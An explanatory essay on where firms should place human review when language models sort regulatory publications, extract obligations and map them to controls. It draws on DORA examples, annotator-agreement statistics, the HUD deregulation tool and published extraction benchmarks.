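# Where to place human review when AI reads regulatory changes

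## How a published rule becomes a task for a firm, and who does what

Regulatory change management means keeping a firm's policies and procedures in line with the law as it changes. A bank, an insurer or a drug maker answers to many authorities, which constantly publish statutes, amended rules, guidance and corrections to earlier texts. Somebody at the firm has to notice each publication, decide whether it concerns the firm, work out what it requires and get the right department to make any changes before the rule takes effect. The steps from publication to changed policy are called the regulatory change workflow. Compliance staff used to do all of it by reading the texts themselves. Many firms now use software, increasingly language models, for part of the reading, so they have to choose their review points, where work stops until a person makes a decision.

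Firms turn to software because of the volume of regulatory changes, and most published figures for that volume come from companies that sell monitoring. Thomson Reuters' *Cost of Compliance 2022* (2022) gives 64,152 regulatory alerts across 190 countries in 2021, or 246 each working day, as counted by a monitoring service the company sold. FinTech Global's *Why real-time regulatory data is vital for compliance* reports the same company's estimate for 2022 as 234 a day from 1,374 regulators, which comes to about 61,000 a year. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) also cites Thomson Reuters for its figure of more than 60,000 regulatory events a year.

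An alert is not a rule, though, and no firm is subject to the rules of all 190 countries. *1,456 New Acts Spark Business Outcry*, from osna.fm, reports a better-defined count by Gesamtmetall, a German metal-industry association that does not sell monitoring but does object to the amount of regulation. The association counted 1,456 European Union legal acts in 2025, the most in over a decade. Of these, 1,196 were implementing acts, which settle the details of how existing law applies.

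A trial by Guo and colleagues provides the most useful figure for the load on a single firm. Their system reads American securities rules, EU investment rules and international bank capital standards, and compares them with a firm's policies. It processed 9,847 updates in four months at one financial institution. In a controlled comparison, analysts took 47 minutes to process an update by hand. At that pace, handling all the updates would have required about twelve people working full time for the four months.

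### From publication to closed task

The Protecting Tenants at Foreclosure Act, a short American law, illustrates these steps. It allows renters to stay in a home under foreclosure for 90 days or until the lease ends, whichever is longer. It lapsed at the end of 2014, and Congress restored it permanently in a bill signed on 24 May 2018. The restored law took effect on 23 June, so banks had a month to prepare. *Promoting Effective Change Management* (Burns, 2019) uses the case to show how a bank should handle such a change. Burns was a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, one of the people who inspect banks for this.

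The work starts with collecting publications from the sources the firm has chosen to watch (regulators' websites, official registers, mailing lists and paid feeds) into a single stream of documents. Later steps can't make up for a document missed here. Software can fetch the documents, but a person chooses the sources, and that choice becomes outdated. *AI Regulatory Change Management* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026), an account from the compliance-software seller SureCloud, quotes the company's product chief, Matt Davies, on the usual failure. A team audits its feeds at launch and the system runs well for six months, but then a regulator changes its publication format and the software misses documents for weeks before anyone notices. Davies recommends checking the list of feeds every quarter.

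Relevance classification determines whether each document in the stream could concern the firm, based on jurisdiction, type of entity, business line and subject. The tenants' law would get tags such as "United States", "mortgage lender" and "foreclosure", and a bank that issued only credit cards could file it and take no further action. In a manual process, an analyst skims the document and decides. In an automated process, software usually classifies it without human review by comparing it with a relevance profile, a description of the firm that compliance staff write and have to revise when the business changes. Relevant documents go into a queue, and the rest go into the set-aside pile, which nobody reads.

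Each document in the queue then goes to obligation extraction, where an analyst, a lawyer or a model finds the sentences that impose a duty and records who must do what. Guo and colleagues store each duty with the party it binds, the action, any condition, the source provision and its modality, meaning whether the text commands, forbids, permits or recommends the action. For the tenants' law, the main entry would be short: a lender that forecloses must let the tenant stay for the longer of the two periods. Long rules that refer to other rules produce much messier lists. If a model extracts the duties, a person may check the list at this stage or may not see it until several steps later.

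Control mapping then matches each duty to the firm's controls, the internal procedures and safeguards meant to meet it. It takes the duties and the firm's catalogue of controls and produces a set of links, along with a list of any duties that no control covers. At our bank, the links might lead to the foreclosure team's letter templates and to the eviction dates in its loan software. An analyst traditionally decides on the links. Software now proposes them, often with a confidence score, which estimates how likely a link is to be right. The catalogue can be the harder part. At the institution where Guo and colleagues tested their system, the compliance platform used a fifteen-year-old taxonomy that sorted its 847 categories by regulatory source, but the platform required results sorted by business function. Connecting the two took about three months, roughly as long as developing the models.

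Next, a person or a program drafts an impact assessment. This short document describes the change, its effective date, the controls it affects, the current state of those controls and a proposed action, which may be to do nothing, amend a policy, amend a control or build a new one. An analyst used to write it from scratch. The assessment is still a proposal at this stage, whoever wrote it.

The next step is interpretation, in which a compliance officer or lawyer uses the draft, the legal text and their knowledge of the firm to decide what the rule requires of it. The same statute can mean different work for different firms. A bank that scrapped its tenant procedures after 2014 would have to write new ones by 23 June, while a bank that had kept them might only need to check that they still worked.

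What a firm must do after a rule change can depend on facts about the firm. *Managing Change Effectively* (Burns, 2016) describes a violation that examiners found after an amendment to Regulation B, a US lending rule. The amendment required lenders to give borrowers a copy of the property appraisal. Because the appraisal was now a required disclosure, any lender that emailed it also had to follow the federal law on electronic signatures. To foresee the problem, someone had to know about the amendment, the electronic signatures law and the bank's habit of using email.

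Once the firm has a position, a manager turns the confirmed assessment into tasks, each with an owner and a deadline. For the tenants' law, Burns would bring in the compliance officer, someone from residential lending and the staff who send foreclosure notices. They would look at procedures, software, vendors and training, and test the change before it went live. Software can create the tasks and follow up with their owners, provided the firm has recorded who owns which control.

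A firm closes a task when it has evidence that the work is done. The result is a changed policy or control, linked to the rule that prompted it. The control owner reports completion, and compliance or audit staff decide whether the change worked. In the tenants' case, Burns would have them test again once the bank has handled enough foreclosures to make a test worthwhile. Firms are often slow to get this far. *Compliance and risk teams are handling regulatory change faster* (2026), a survey by the monitoring company CUBE, put the share of firms that embed a change within a year at 61%, up from 26% in 2025. Over the same period, confidence in compliance outcomes fell from 59% to 45%.

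### Missed items and false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 publications arrive in a month and 50 of them concern the firm. The software flags 60, of which 45 are relevant and 15 are false alarms. The five relevant publications it did not flag are missed items.

Recall is the share of relevant items that the system finds, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Either number can look good on its own. Software that flagged all 1,000 publications would have perfect recall but only 5% precision, and it would save no work. The balance between the two depends on the thresholds, which are the scores below which a case goes to a person.

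When the software raises a false alarm, an analyst reads the item, sees that it does not apply and closes it. The firm loses a few minutes and knows it. The five missed items sit among 935 documents that the software filed correctly, and nothing about them looks different. Because no task exists for them, no deadline passes and no manager gets a reminder. The firm learns of them only if an examiner or a customer finds them.

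This makes recall much harder to measure than precision. Analysts review everything the system flags, so their ordinary work yields the precision figure. Measuring recall also requires knowing what the system missed, which Guo and colleagues could estimate only because the institution kept its manual process running alongside the software. They counted gaps, places where the firm's policies fell short of a duty, so the figures describe the whole chain and not just the relevance filter. The system flagged 1,243 potential gaps and analysts confirmed 1,127, a precision of 90.7%. The manual process caught another 47 that the system had missed, which puts recall at 96.0%. Without the manual process, those 47 gaps would have gone unnoticed and the system would have appeared to perform better.

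The researchers acknowledge that this recall figure is an estimate, since people and software may overlook the same things. Running both in parallel cost $48,200 a month, compared with $45,000 for the manual process, and analysts still reviewed every output.

Surveys of missed rules have the same problem, because respondents can report only the misses they know about. In RegASK's *More Than a Third of Organizations Missed a Regulatory Requirement* (2025), a survey by another software seller, 37% of regulatory teams said their organisation had missed a requirement in the past year.

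### How three providers say they divide the work

SureCloud, the law firm Simmons & Simmons and the consultancy Implement Consulting Group have each described how people and machines share these steps. All three sell the services they describe, and only Implement reports a test result.

In SureCloud's version, as Few-Wiegratz describes it, software collects and classifies publications, maps them to controls and scores its confidence in each mapping. Low-confidence mappings go to an analyst, while high-confidence ones proceed to a draft impact assessment. An analyst must then review every draft, confirm or correct the mapping and apply knowledge of the firm before anyone acts. An analyst therefore looks at every flagged change, and the confidence score only determines when that first happens. The software makes the final decision in the relevance filter, which archives publications outside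 the firm's profile without an analyst confirming that they belong there. Few-Wiegratz calls classification "reliable and mature" but gives no accuracy figures, and warns that relevant publications will be missed if the profile is narrow or outdated.

Simmons & Simmons involves people much more closely. Its *Case study* (2026) describes a language model that breaks legal texts into separate provisions, summarises and tags the obligations, and gathers the client's controls and policies under each one. Lawyers check all of the model's outputs at every stage and judge whether the controls are sufficient. The firm advertises coverage of more than 100 jurisdictions and weekly updates, but reports neither an error rate nor the time saved. Checking every output is a strong safeguard against a bad summary, but a weaker one against an obligation the model failed to extract, because there is no output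 to check. A lawyer would notice the omission only by going back to the source text.

Implement Consulting Group's *From regulatory noise to actionable change* (2026) describes a filter the firm built for a global life-sciences company. A model compares each regulatory update against "lenses", which are plain-language descriptions of the client's business. It uses one lens to check whether the change applies in a country where the company operates, and another to match the topic to processes such as manufacturing. On more than 1,500 historical items, the filter removed 42% as irrelevant without removing any relevant ones (100% recall).

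The 42% makes this a good result, because a filter that removed nothing would also have had perfect recall. How much it proves depends on who decided which historical items were relevant. If the answers came from the client's past decisions, the filter would be counted as correct for removing an item that the client's experts had wrongly dismissed. Implement also tried using AI to find the company documents that each update affected and draft the changes, but that part was not ready for production. One part of the design worth copying is that the company's experts also receive the rejected items, each with the reason for its rejection, so a person can at least look through them.

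Everyday practice is often less orderly than these designs. In Regology's *The state of regulatory compliance in 2026*, again a vendor's survey, more than 80% of respondents rely mainly on manual processes, and as many track their obligations in spreadsheets. Other teams rely heavily on AI. Wright (2026), in *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*, reports a survey of multinational companies in which 40% of compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review.

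### The claim behind the designs

Sellers of these systems commonly justify the division of labour by claiming that sorting is reliable enough to automate but interpretation is not. Few-Wiegratz writes that classification is accurate enough to run "without significant analyst oversight", while only people can reliably say what a change requires of a particular firm. In the example given, software can usefully tag an update to the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance as relevant to access controls, but it cannot reliably declare the firm's access settings non-compliant. Wolters Kluwer's *Why “AI-first” compliance programs often fail* (2026), from another company that sells compliance products, divides the work in nearly the same way and assigns obligation extraction to the machine.

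Neither company offers measurements for either half, and the claim suits a seller, who can promise savings on the reading while the customer remains responsible for the answer. The claim also combines two arguments. The first is that a model will get the interpretation wrong. The second is about accountability. Wolters Kluwer argues that a bank cannot defend a decision to an examiner by pointing to a model. That would hold even if the model were right, so accuracy figures can test only the first argument.

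The figures would have to cover people as well as software. Few-Wiegratz writes that two analysts reviewing the same publication routinely disagree about which controls it affects. If so, firms are measuring the software against inconsistent human judgment. SureCloud already lets software attempt to identify the affected controls.

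## Which steps are classification and which are interpretation

The text of the law behind Few-Wiegratz's access-control example shows how many decisions lie between tagging an update and judging whether a firm complies.

### One provision, five decisions

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation, sets security requirements for financial firms' computer systems. Article 9(4)(c) requires firms to limit physical and logical access to their information and technology "to what is required for legitimate and approved functions and activities only", and to manage access rights soundly. Logical access means access through software, such as a login. Before a firm can say it complies, someone has to decide whether DORA covers the firm, whether an exemption or a lighter regime applies, whether the sentence imposes a duty, which controls the duty affects, and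 whether those controls are sufficient.

Deciding whether DORA covers a company takes more than checking the list of 21 kinds of entity in Article 2. Article 3 defines most of them by pointing to other EU laws, so a payments company has to read the payment services directive to learn whether it is a "payment institution". The last item on the list is companies that supply technology services. DORA applies to them, but Article 2 leaves them out of the term "financial entities", and Article 9 binds only financial entities. A cloud provider is therefore covered by the regulation but not bound by Article 9, and a system that stores a single yes or no for each law will get one of the two wrong.

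Exemptions from DORA depend on facts about the firm and sometimes on national decisions. DORA does not apply to small or medium-sized insurance brokers. Member states may also exclude certain institutions listed in a separate banking directive, and a reader cannot tell from DORA whether they have. For small and non-interconnected investment firms and a few other groups, Article 16 replaces Articles 5 to 15 with a shorter list of requirements, which does not mention access rights. A lawyer would also check the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which adds detail to both the full regime and this lighter one.

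Even the numerical limits can be read in more than one way. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and a turnover "and/or" balance sheet total of no more than €2 million. If only one of the two financial figures has to be within the limit, a crowdfunding platform with six employees, a turnover of €3 million and a balance sheet total of €1 million is a microenterprise and may review its risk framework "periodically". If both have to be, it must review the framework every year.

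Deciding whether a sentence is a duty is closer to classification, since "shall" usually marks a duty in DORA and "may" a permission. Yet point (c) of Article 9(4) contains neither word. Its subject and "shall" are in the line that introduces points (a) to (f), so software that splits the text at each point loses them. The "shall" about access rights in Article 15 applies to the European supervisory authorities, who had to draft more detailed standards. Point (b) of Article 9(4) requires a sound network structure that "may include" automatic isolation of systems under attack. An analyst could record isolation as optional and miss the sentence below the list, under which firms "shall" design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly.

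Someone has to know the firm to choose the controls. Logical access corresponds directly to the procedures for logins and permissions. Physical access involves door badges and data-centre keys, which the facilities department may manage and the catalogue of security controls may omit. DORA defines an information asset as a collection of information, "either tangible or intangible, that is worth protecting". A room of paper loan files fits that definition, so someone has to decide whether the archive belongs on the list.

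The next step is to judge whether the control is sufficient. Suppose a bank reviews everyone's permissions twice a year, and an employee who moves from trading to payments keeps her trading permissions for five months. Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether this is sound administration. It calls for "appropriate" security tools, and under Article 4 firms must apply these requirements in proportion to their size, their risk profile and the complexity of their business. A half-yearly review might be enough for a small fund manager but not for a large bank.

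### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance the facts that decide a case, as a speed limit does. A standard names a quality and leaves someone to judge each case, as a duty to drive with reasonable care does. DORA's exemption for pension institutions whose schemes have no more than 15 members in total is a rule, while terms like "appropriate" and "sound administration" are standards. Rules take little effort to apply and their results are easy to predict, but they fit unforeseen events badly. Standards adapt better but require a new judgment each time.

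Rules need judgment as well as standards do, so the work can't be divided by giving machines the rules and people the standards. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A family car is plainly a vehicle, but the word alone does not settle whether an electric toy car is one. General terms have a core of clear cases and an edge where somebody has to choose, a feature Hart called open texture. He thought it was unavoidable because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not settled what they want in the cases they never imagined.

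The same step can be classification in one case and interpretation in another, because open texture depends on the case. Whether DORA applies is clear for a large bank, but the question may need a lawyer for a start-up whose app holds customers' money for an hour on its way to a shop. A firm therefore can't label scope decisions "classification" once and for all. It can only say that most of its own scope decisions are easy, and it needs some evidence for that.

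### Do two people give the same label?

A rough test is to have two competent people label the same items independently, then compare their answers. If they nearly always agree, the step can be treated as classification. If they often differ, it requires a judgment that their instructions don't settle.

Simply counting how often they agree can mislead, especially when one answer is rare. Suppose that Anna and Ben separately sort a month's 1,000 publications, and each marks 50 as relevant:

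| | Ben: relevant | Ben: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: relevant | 30 | 20 |
| Anna: not relevant | 20 | 930 |

They agree on 960 items, or 96%, which sounds excellent. But most of those are obvious rejects, and two people who handed out labels at random, each marking 5% as relevant, would also agree most of the time. They would both say "relevant" on 0.05 × 0.05 of the items and both say "not relevant" on 0.95 × 0.95, for a total of 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

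kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Anna and Ben, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The same table shows why low agreement limits what an accuracy figure can mean. If Ben were scored like software, with Anna's labels as the answer key, he would find 30 of her 50 relevant items, giving him 60% recall and 60% precision, even though he may be good at his job. If a vendor trains a model that reaches 95% recall and precision against Anna's labels, the vendor has shown that the model reproduces Anna's view of relevance. The same model would score around 60% against Ben's labels.

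A firm can have a third expert settle the disputed items and then test the software against those decisions. This is sensible because a firm needs one consistent position even where the law allows two. The accuracy figure then measures agreement with the third expert, so the firm should report the original disagreement alongside it.

### What the published agreement figures show

Guo and colleagues had three compliance experts label regulatory sentences under shared guidelines, and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Overall agreement was 0.84. It was highest, at 0.89, for modality, the four-way label for the type of duty, and was 0.86 for marking the parties, thresholds and other terms in a sentence. Agreement fell to 0.78 for cross-references, where the expert identifies the provision that a sentence relies on, mainly because some references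 carry no citation. For example, Article 9(4)(d) of DORA requires strong authentication based on "relevant standards" but does not name them.

Agreement was lower in a study with a narrower question. *EURO-5K* (Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues, 2026) labelled 5,253 sentences from 136 EU legal acts by whether each imposes a reporting duty, meaning a duty to submit information to an authority for supervision. A language model reviewed candidate labels and people then checked them blind, with a kappa of 0.613.

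Deciding whether a sentence states a reporting duty takes several judgments, though it sounds easier than sorting duties into four types. The sentence must contain a reporting action and mandatory language, be addressed to an oversight authority, and concern information rather than conduct. It must also mainly express the duty to report, not the content of the report. Koniaris and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the annual report member states submit to the Commission "shall include" certain information. They classify it as a non-duty because it only specifies the report's contents, but a compliance officer making a to-do list might well count it as a duty.

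Koniaris and colleagues chose how to define a reporting requirement. They started from passages that legal experts at the European Commission's research centre had marked as reporting requirements, and reclassified some because the new definition excluded rules of conduct and public disclosures. They also dropped the condition in the Commission's policy definition that reporting must be periodic. This matters for texts like DORA, which requires firms to send a report on their risk framework to the authority when the authority requests it. A definition limited to periodic reports would exclude that duty.

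Their results also show how a model can agree with an answer key more closely than people agree with each other. The published counts for one of their models imply a kappa of about 0.88 between its answers and the final labels, against 0.613 among the human checkers. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the people may have been checking harder sentences than the test average. Still, the model had thousands of examples of the settled convention to learn from, and its score shows that it learned that convention. A firm that defines a reporting duty differently would have to test the model again.

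One result does not fit the division between sorting and judgment. Guo and colleagues also had 423 pairs of duties and policies from one institution labelled as compliant, a partial gap or a full gap. This task is close to judging sufficiency, yet people agreed on it slightly more (kappa 0.81) than on cross-references. That may be partly because the task compares one text with another. For example, a policy can match a duty perfectly by requiring old permissions to be removed within a day, but if the IT department takes five months to remove them, an expert who sees only the policy cannot know that.

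Analysts can agree on a label and still be wrong, because people trained the same way, with the same guidelines, can share a mistake. If every analyst at a bank takes "access" to mean logins, they will all link Article 9(4)(c) to the same login controls and miss the door badges, yet their kappa will be perfect. To find such an error, the firm needs someone with different knowledge, such as the building manager, or a comparison of the labels with what later went wrong.

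### A legal judgment in a yes-or-no column

In a 2025 US government project, a sorting label hid a legal question. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, built an AI tool to find federal regulations that no law required. The plan was to analyse about 200,000 regulations, of which some 100,000 would be fit to cut, according to Public Citizen's *WaPo*, which excerpts the Washington Post's report. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) served as a case study. Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration's use of AI, sought the records, and its *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* reports that the instructions circulated at HUD in May and June 2025.

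The slides and reviewer instructions in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) describe a spreadsheet with one section of a regulation in each row. The "Statutorily Required" column contained the tool's finding, YES or NO, and staff answered AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE.

To fill in that column, someone has to interpret a statute, and the heading leaves out regulations that a statute allows but doesn't require, which are also lawful. The tool's analysis also went well beyond statutes. Its nine criteria included whether a regulation had a clear basis in the "best reading" of the law, but also whether its costs outweighed its benefits, whether it impeded innovation and whether it burdened small businesses. The instructions describe these last three as high-level policy matters. Another criterion counted against any regulation that only restated its statute, even though such a regulation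 has about as firm a legal basis as a regulation can have.

The tool worked from the statutes that each regulation cites as its authority. If the requirement came from a statute the regulation did not cite, the tool would not have had that text.

HUD could not have worked out the tool's accuracy from the reviewers' answers either. Staff were to choose DISAGREE with a NO if they thought the section was required by law or necessary for some other reason, so a count of disagreements would have mixed legal errors with differences over policy. The form also made deleting a section easier than keeping one. Elimination was "the default case", and a reviewer had to write three or four sentences to keep a section against the tool's finding, but only about one to delete a section against it.

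Reports of the results disagree. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* says that DOGE had deleted more than a thousand regulations. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law, still tasked with deleting half of US regulations* describes the same figure, 1,083, as decisions about sections of regulations, which can include decisions to keep them. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* cites a person familiar with the records, who said they do not show whether HUD rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. The public evidence of errors comes from one unnamed HUD employee, whom The Daily Beast quotes from the Washington Post. The employee said that in a couple of places the tool had classified language as outside the statute because it "read the language wrong". This account establishes that such errors happened but not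 how often.

Like HUD, the Treasury has tried this, reporting a tool that picks out regulations for rescission and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

A compliance team can make the mistake of combining several decisions in one column headed "Applicable?". A NO there might mean that the firm is out of scope, that an exemption covers it, or that the duty applies but existing controls already meet it. If each decision has its own column, a reviewer can check each answer, and the team can count how often each decision is corrected.

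### Three questions for each decision

Once the decisions are separate, a designer can ask of each one how much interpretation it contains, what an error would cost, and whether anyone would notice the error. Blind comparison helps with the interpretation question. The other two depend on what the firm does with the answer. For an investment firm facing Article 9(4)(c), they might come out like this:

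| Decision | Interpretation | Cost of an error | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does DORA cover the firm? | Little for a typical firm, much for an unusual one | A wrong "no" loses every duty in the regulation | Probably not, since no task exists |
| Does a lighter regime apply? | Some, in the definitions and thresholds | A wrong "yes" drops Articles 5 to 15; a wrong "no" wastes money | The waste perhaps, the missing duties rarely |
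| Is this sentence a duty? | Usually little | One missing or false entry | A false entry yes; a missing one only by going back to the text |
| Which controls does it touch? | Some, and much knowledge of the firm | A control stays as it was | The owner of a wrongly linked control will object; the owner of a forgotten one hears nothing |
| Are the controls sufficient? | Much | A breach, or an upgrade nobody needed | Often, through testing, audit or an incident |

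The amount of interpretation in a step is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to where to place human review. Judging sufficiency is the hardest decision in the table, but it leaves a written assessment that a colleague can dispute and an auditor can test. Getting coverage right may take no legal skill, but a wrong answer prevents all the later steps in which someone might have caught the error.

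Coverage and exemptions depend on facts about the firm that change slowly, so a lawyer can decide once that the firm is a small and non-interconnected investment firm, record the figures behind that decision, and let software apply it to each new publication. Someone has to monitor the firm's accounts and reopen the decision when those figures change, because no regulator publishes a notice when a particular firm outgrows the lighter regime.

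## How reliable automated classification of regulatory text is

After a lawyer has recorded the firm's type, software has to sort new publications by comparing each one with that record. This sorting has the least published evidence behind it, although sellers describe it as the mature part of the job. Researchers have tested obligation extraction far more thoroughly, mostly on EU law, but have barely tested control mapping.

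### Relevance classification

Nobody independent of the sellers seems to have published a test of software that sorts a stream of regulatory publications for a particular firm. The best figure comes from Implement Consulting Group, whose own filter removed 42% of about 1,500 historical items without discarding any relevant ones.

The closest independent work comes from health research, where teams scan trial registries and funding records for early signs of new treatments. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) simulates how much of that reading an AI-assisted workflow could save. The workflow did well on registry entries about AI innovations, but it did no better than random selection on entries about rare and repurposed medicines, because those entries contained too little information. The software also estimated when a reader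 would have found 95% of the relevant records and could stop, but in some runs that estimate came too early.

The same tool, used on the same kind of record, therefore ranged from good to useless depending on the topic. A relevance filter could have just as little information to work with if a regulatory feed supplies only a title and a one-line summary.

### Working out what an amendment changes

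Many publications amend an older text, and their relevance depends on what changed, which can be very little. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example from British legislation in which two versions, dated 2012 and 2022, differ in four of 351 lines. An ordinary comparison program will list those lines without AI. The official website's notes about amendments also help, but the newer text stated an amendment made on that version's date in only 62% of pairs of successive versions, so a firm still has to compare the texts.

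Telling whether a change alters anyone's duties is much harder. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) followed individual obligations from the proposed to the final versions of US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. Their program scored how similar the two wordings were, treating a score of 0.85 to 0.95 as an editorial change and 0.55 to 0.85 as a substantive one. Fan and Yao then read 150 pairs without seeing the scores and judged, for each pair, whether a regulated company would have to behave differently.

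The two readers agreed well on whether a change was editorial or substantive (kappa 0.82), but the program hardly agreed with them (kappa 0.14). It recognised only about half of the substantive changes. When it called a change editorial, it was right less than a fifth of the time by one reader's labels and a fifth of the time by the other's. A similarity score measures how much of the wording survived, so a substantive change such as replacing "90 days" with "30 days" barely lowers it.

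Language models ought to do better because they can consider meaning, but much of the evidence comes from models checking models. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare proposed and final US rules and sort the changes into 14 types. The model labelled 5,457 changes as cosmetic. When it reviewed those changes again with fuller definitions, it reclassified 1,972 of them (36%) as substantive.

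Some of that shift comes from the second set of instructions, which told the model to choose "substantive" when in doubt. People also checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps in the project and found 95% of them right. But that average covers many different tasks, and it doesn't measure how often a change labeled "cosmetic" adds a new duty. A firm that files cosmetic amendments without review needs to test that label separately.

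### Obligation extraction

Researchers usually report extraction results as F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. For example, Koniaris and colleagues tried a simple keyword search that had 90.9% precision but only 22.8% recall. The ordinary average of those figures is 0.57, but F1 is 0.37.

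F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which rarely suits a compliance team. A system with 95% precision and 80% recall has the same F1 (0.87) as one with 80% precision and 95% recall, but it misses four times as many duties. A buyer should therefore ask for both precision and recall.

EURO-5K, a collection of EU sentences that Koniaris and colleagues labelled for reporting duties, provides the most detailed test. They started with 30,432 passages that experts had marked in 136 legal acts. Some were headings or form labels, and about a third covered several sentences, so the team filtered the passages and split them up again before the model review and blind human check. Then, in each of three rounds, they trained a model on the labels so far, had it search the sentences presumed to contain no reporting duty for any that had been missed, and checked what it found.

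The finished collection has 5,253 sentences, of which 1,751 are reporting duties. Another 532 are deliberately difficult non-duties, such as rules of conduct that use similar language. The labels aren't perfect, because any duty that both the experts and the search model overlooked is labeled a non-duty, and a system that misses it is scored as correct.

Koniaris and colleagues tested each method on 788 sentences, including 263 duties, from acts they kept out of the training data. They compared the keyword search and a set of grammar rules with several language models. BERT is a small model from 2018, and Legal-BERT is a version trained on legal text. Llama, Mistral and Saul are larger, with seven or eight billion parameters, and Saul is Mistral with extra legal training. "Fine-tuned" means the team trained the model further on the labelled sentences. The last column gives recall on 257 financial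 reporting duties from a separate collection.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on the 257 outside duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 90.9% | 22.8% | 0.37 | not tested |
| Grammar rules | 71.0% | 74.5% | 0.73 | not tested |
| Llama, given instructions and five examples | 64.2% | 93.5% | 0.76 | not tested |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 92.0% | 0.87 | 84.0% |
| BERT, with only a small add-on trained | 66.7% | 92.0% | 0.77 | 88.7% |
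| Legal-BERT, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.88 | 86.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 86.7% | 91.6% | 0.89 | 67.7% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 85.8% | 87.5% | 0.87 | 87.9% |
| Saul, fine-tuned | 83.3% | 90.9% | 0.87 | 90.3% |

The best models had precision of 85 to 87%, so about one flagged sentence in seven was a false alarm. Llama, which had the highest F1, missed 22 of the 263 duties. The scoring required a model to mark exactly the right stretch of text. The BERT models do better on the published counts if a firm only needs the right sentence. By that measure, Legal-BERT flagged 247 of the 263 duties with 28 false alarms, an F1 of 0.92.

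Llama had the highest F1 on the outside collection but the lowest recall, missing 83 of the 257 financial duties while Saul missed 25. A firm that chose its model by published F1 would therefore have picked Llama.

Koniaris and colleagues read the 29 duties missed by BERT with the small add-on and found that most fell outside their own narrower definition of a reporting duty. Some were sentences in which the European Commission must inform member states or publish a report, and a bank loses nothing if software skips those. A minority were real misses with unusual wording. In one example, which is unusual for a financial collection, the company licensed to sell a medicine "may notify the Agency".

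Llama may have applied the narrow definition more strictly than the other models. On a third collection, which covered general EU rules, it flagged the fewest sentences, and 23 of the 25 the researchers checked were reporting duties. Either way, its recall for a firm depends on what the firm wants to count as a reporting duty.

These models are small. Of the studies here, only *From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) tests a large general model. Nair and Anish asked GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, to pick out every clause in the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and its AI Act that implies something a software system must do. This task is narrower than obligation extraction, and the engineers who wrote the answer key had no legal training.

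GPT-5 raised 61 false alarms among the 398 GDPR clauses and 113 among the 574 in the AI Act. Nair and Anish do not list the misses, but their accuracy figures imply about six in the GDPR and none in the AI Act. Recall would then be about 95% for the GDPR and 100% for the AI Act, with precision of only about 63% and 55%. Their F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.78 are averages over the relevant and irrelevant clauses, so they don't show that nearly all the errors were false alarms.

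Llama also flagged too much when Koniaris and colleagues gave it only instructions and examples, missing 17 duties and raising 137 false alarms. These are only two tests, but they suggest that a model working from instructions tends to over-flag. For a firm, a false alarm is better than a missed duty because an analyst will see it.

GPT-5 was worse at recording the details of a clause than at finding it. It caught 84% of the GDPR's cross-references and 87% of the AI Act's, partly because it overlooked phrases like "paragraphs 1 and 2". Reviewers rated the correctness of its restated clauses at an average of 3.74 out of 5 for the GDPR and 3.54 for the AI Act. The low scores came mainly from clauses with exceptions or conditions. An extracted list can therefore contain every duty and still describe some of them wrongly.

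Fan and Yao's system for extracting obligations from US regulatory text uses grammar rules to find sentences with words such as "must", then has GPT-5 verify them. They read 66 obligations extracted from one renewable fuel rule and rated 53 good, 10 borderline and 3 bad. Precision is 0.95 if the borderline cases count as correct and 0.80 if they count as errors. The three bad ones were all sentences like "EPA may publish", which give the agency a power but require nothing of a company.

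The sample is small, and it comes from a rule that the researchers used while developing the system. They did not measure recall, but on another proposed rule, the grammar rules led to 569 verified obligations, and a second pass designed to catch omissions found 278 more. The first pass therefore missed about a third of the obligations, and possibly more, and a precision check on its output would not have revealed the omissions.

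### Control mapping

No one seems to have published an independent test of matching legal duties to a firm's own controls. The nearest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who built the system they tested and compared duties with written policies instead of controls.

ComplianceNLP stores 12,847 regulatory provisions in a database that also records which ones amend or refer to others. A BERT-type model extracts the parties, the type of duty and the cross-references from each new text. The system then scores how closely each duty matches each clause in the firm's policies. If the best match scores below a threshold, a Llama model classifies the policy as complying with the duty, partly falling short or missing it, and drafts a report. A separate program checks that the cited sources support the report.

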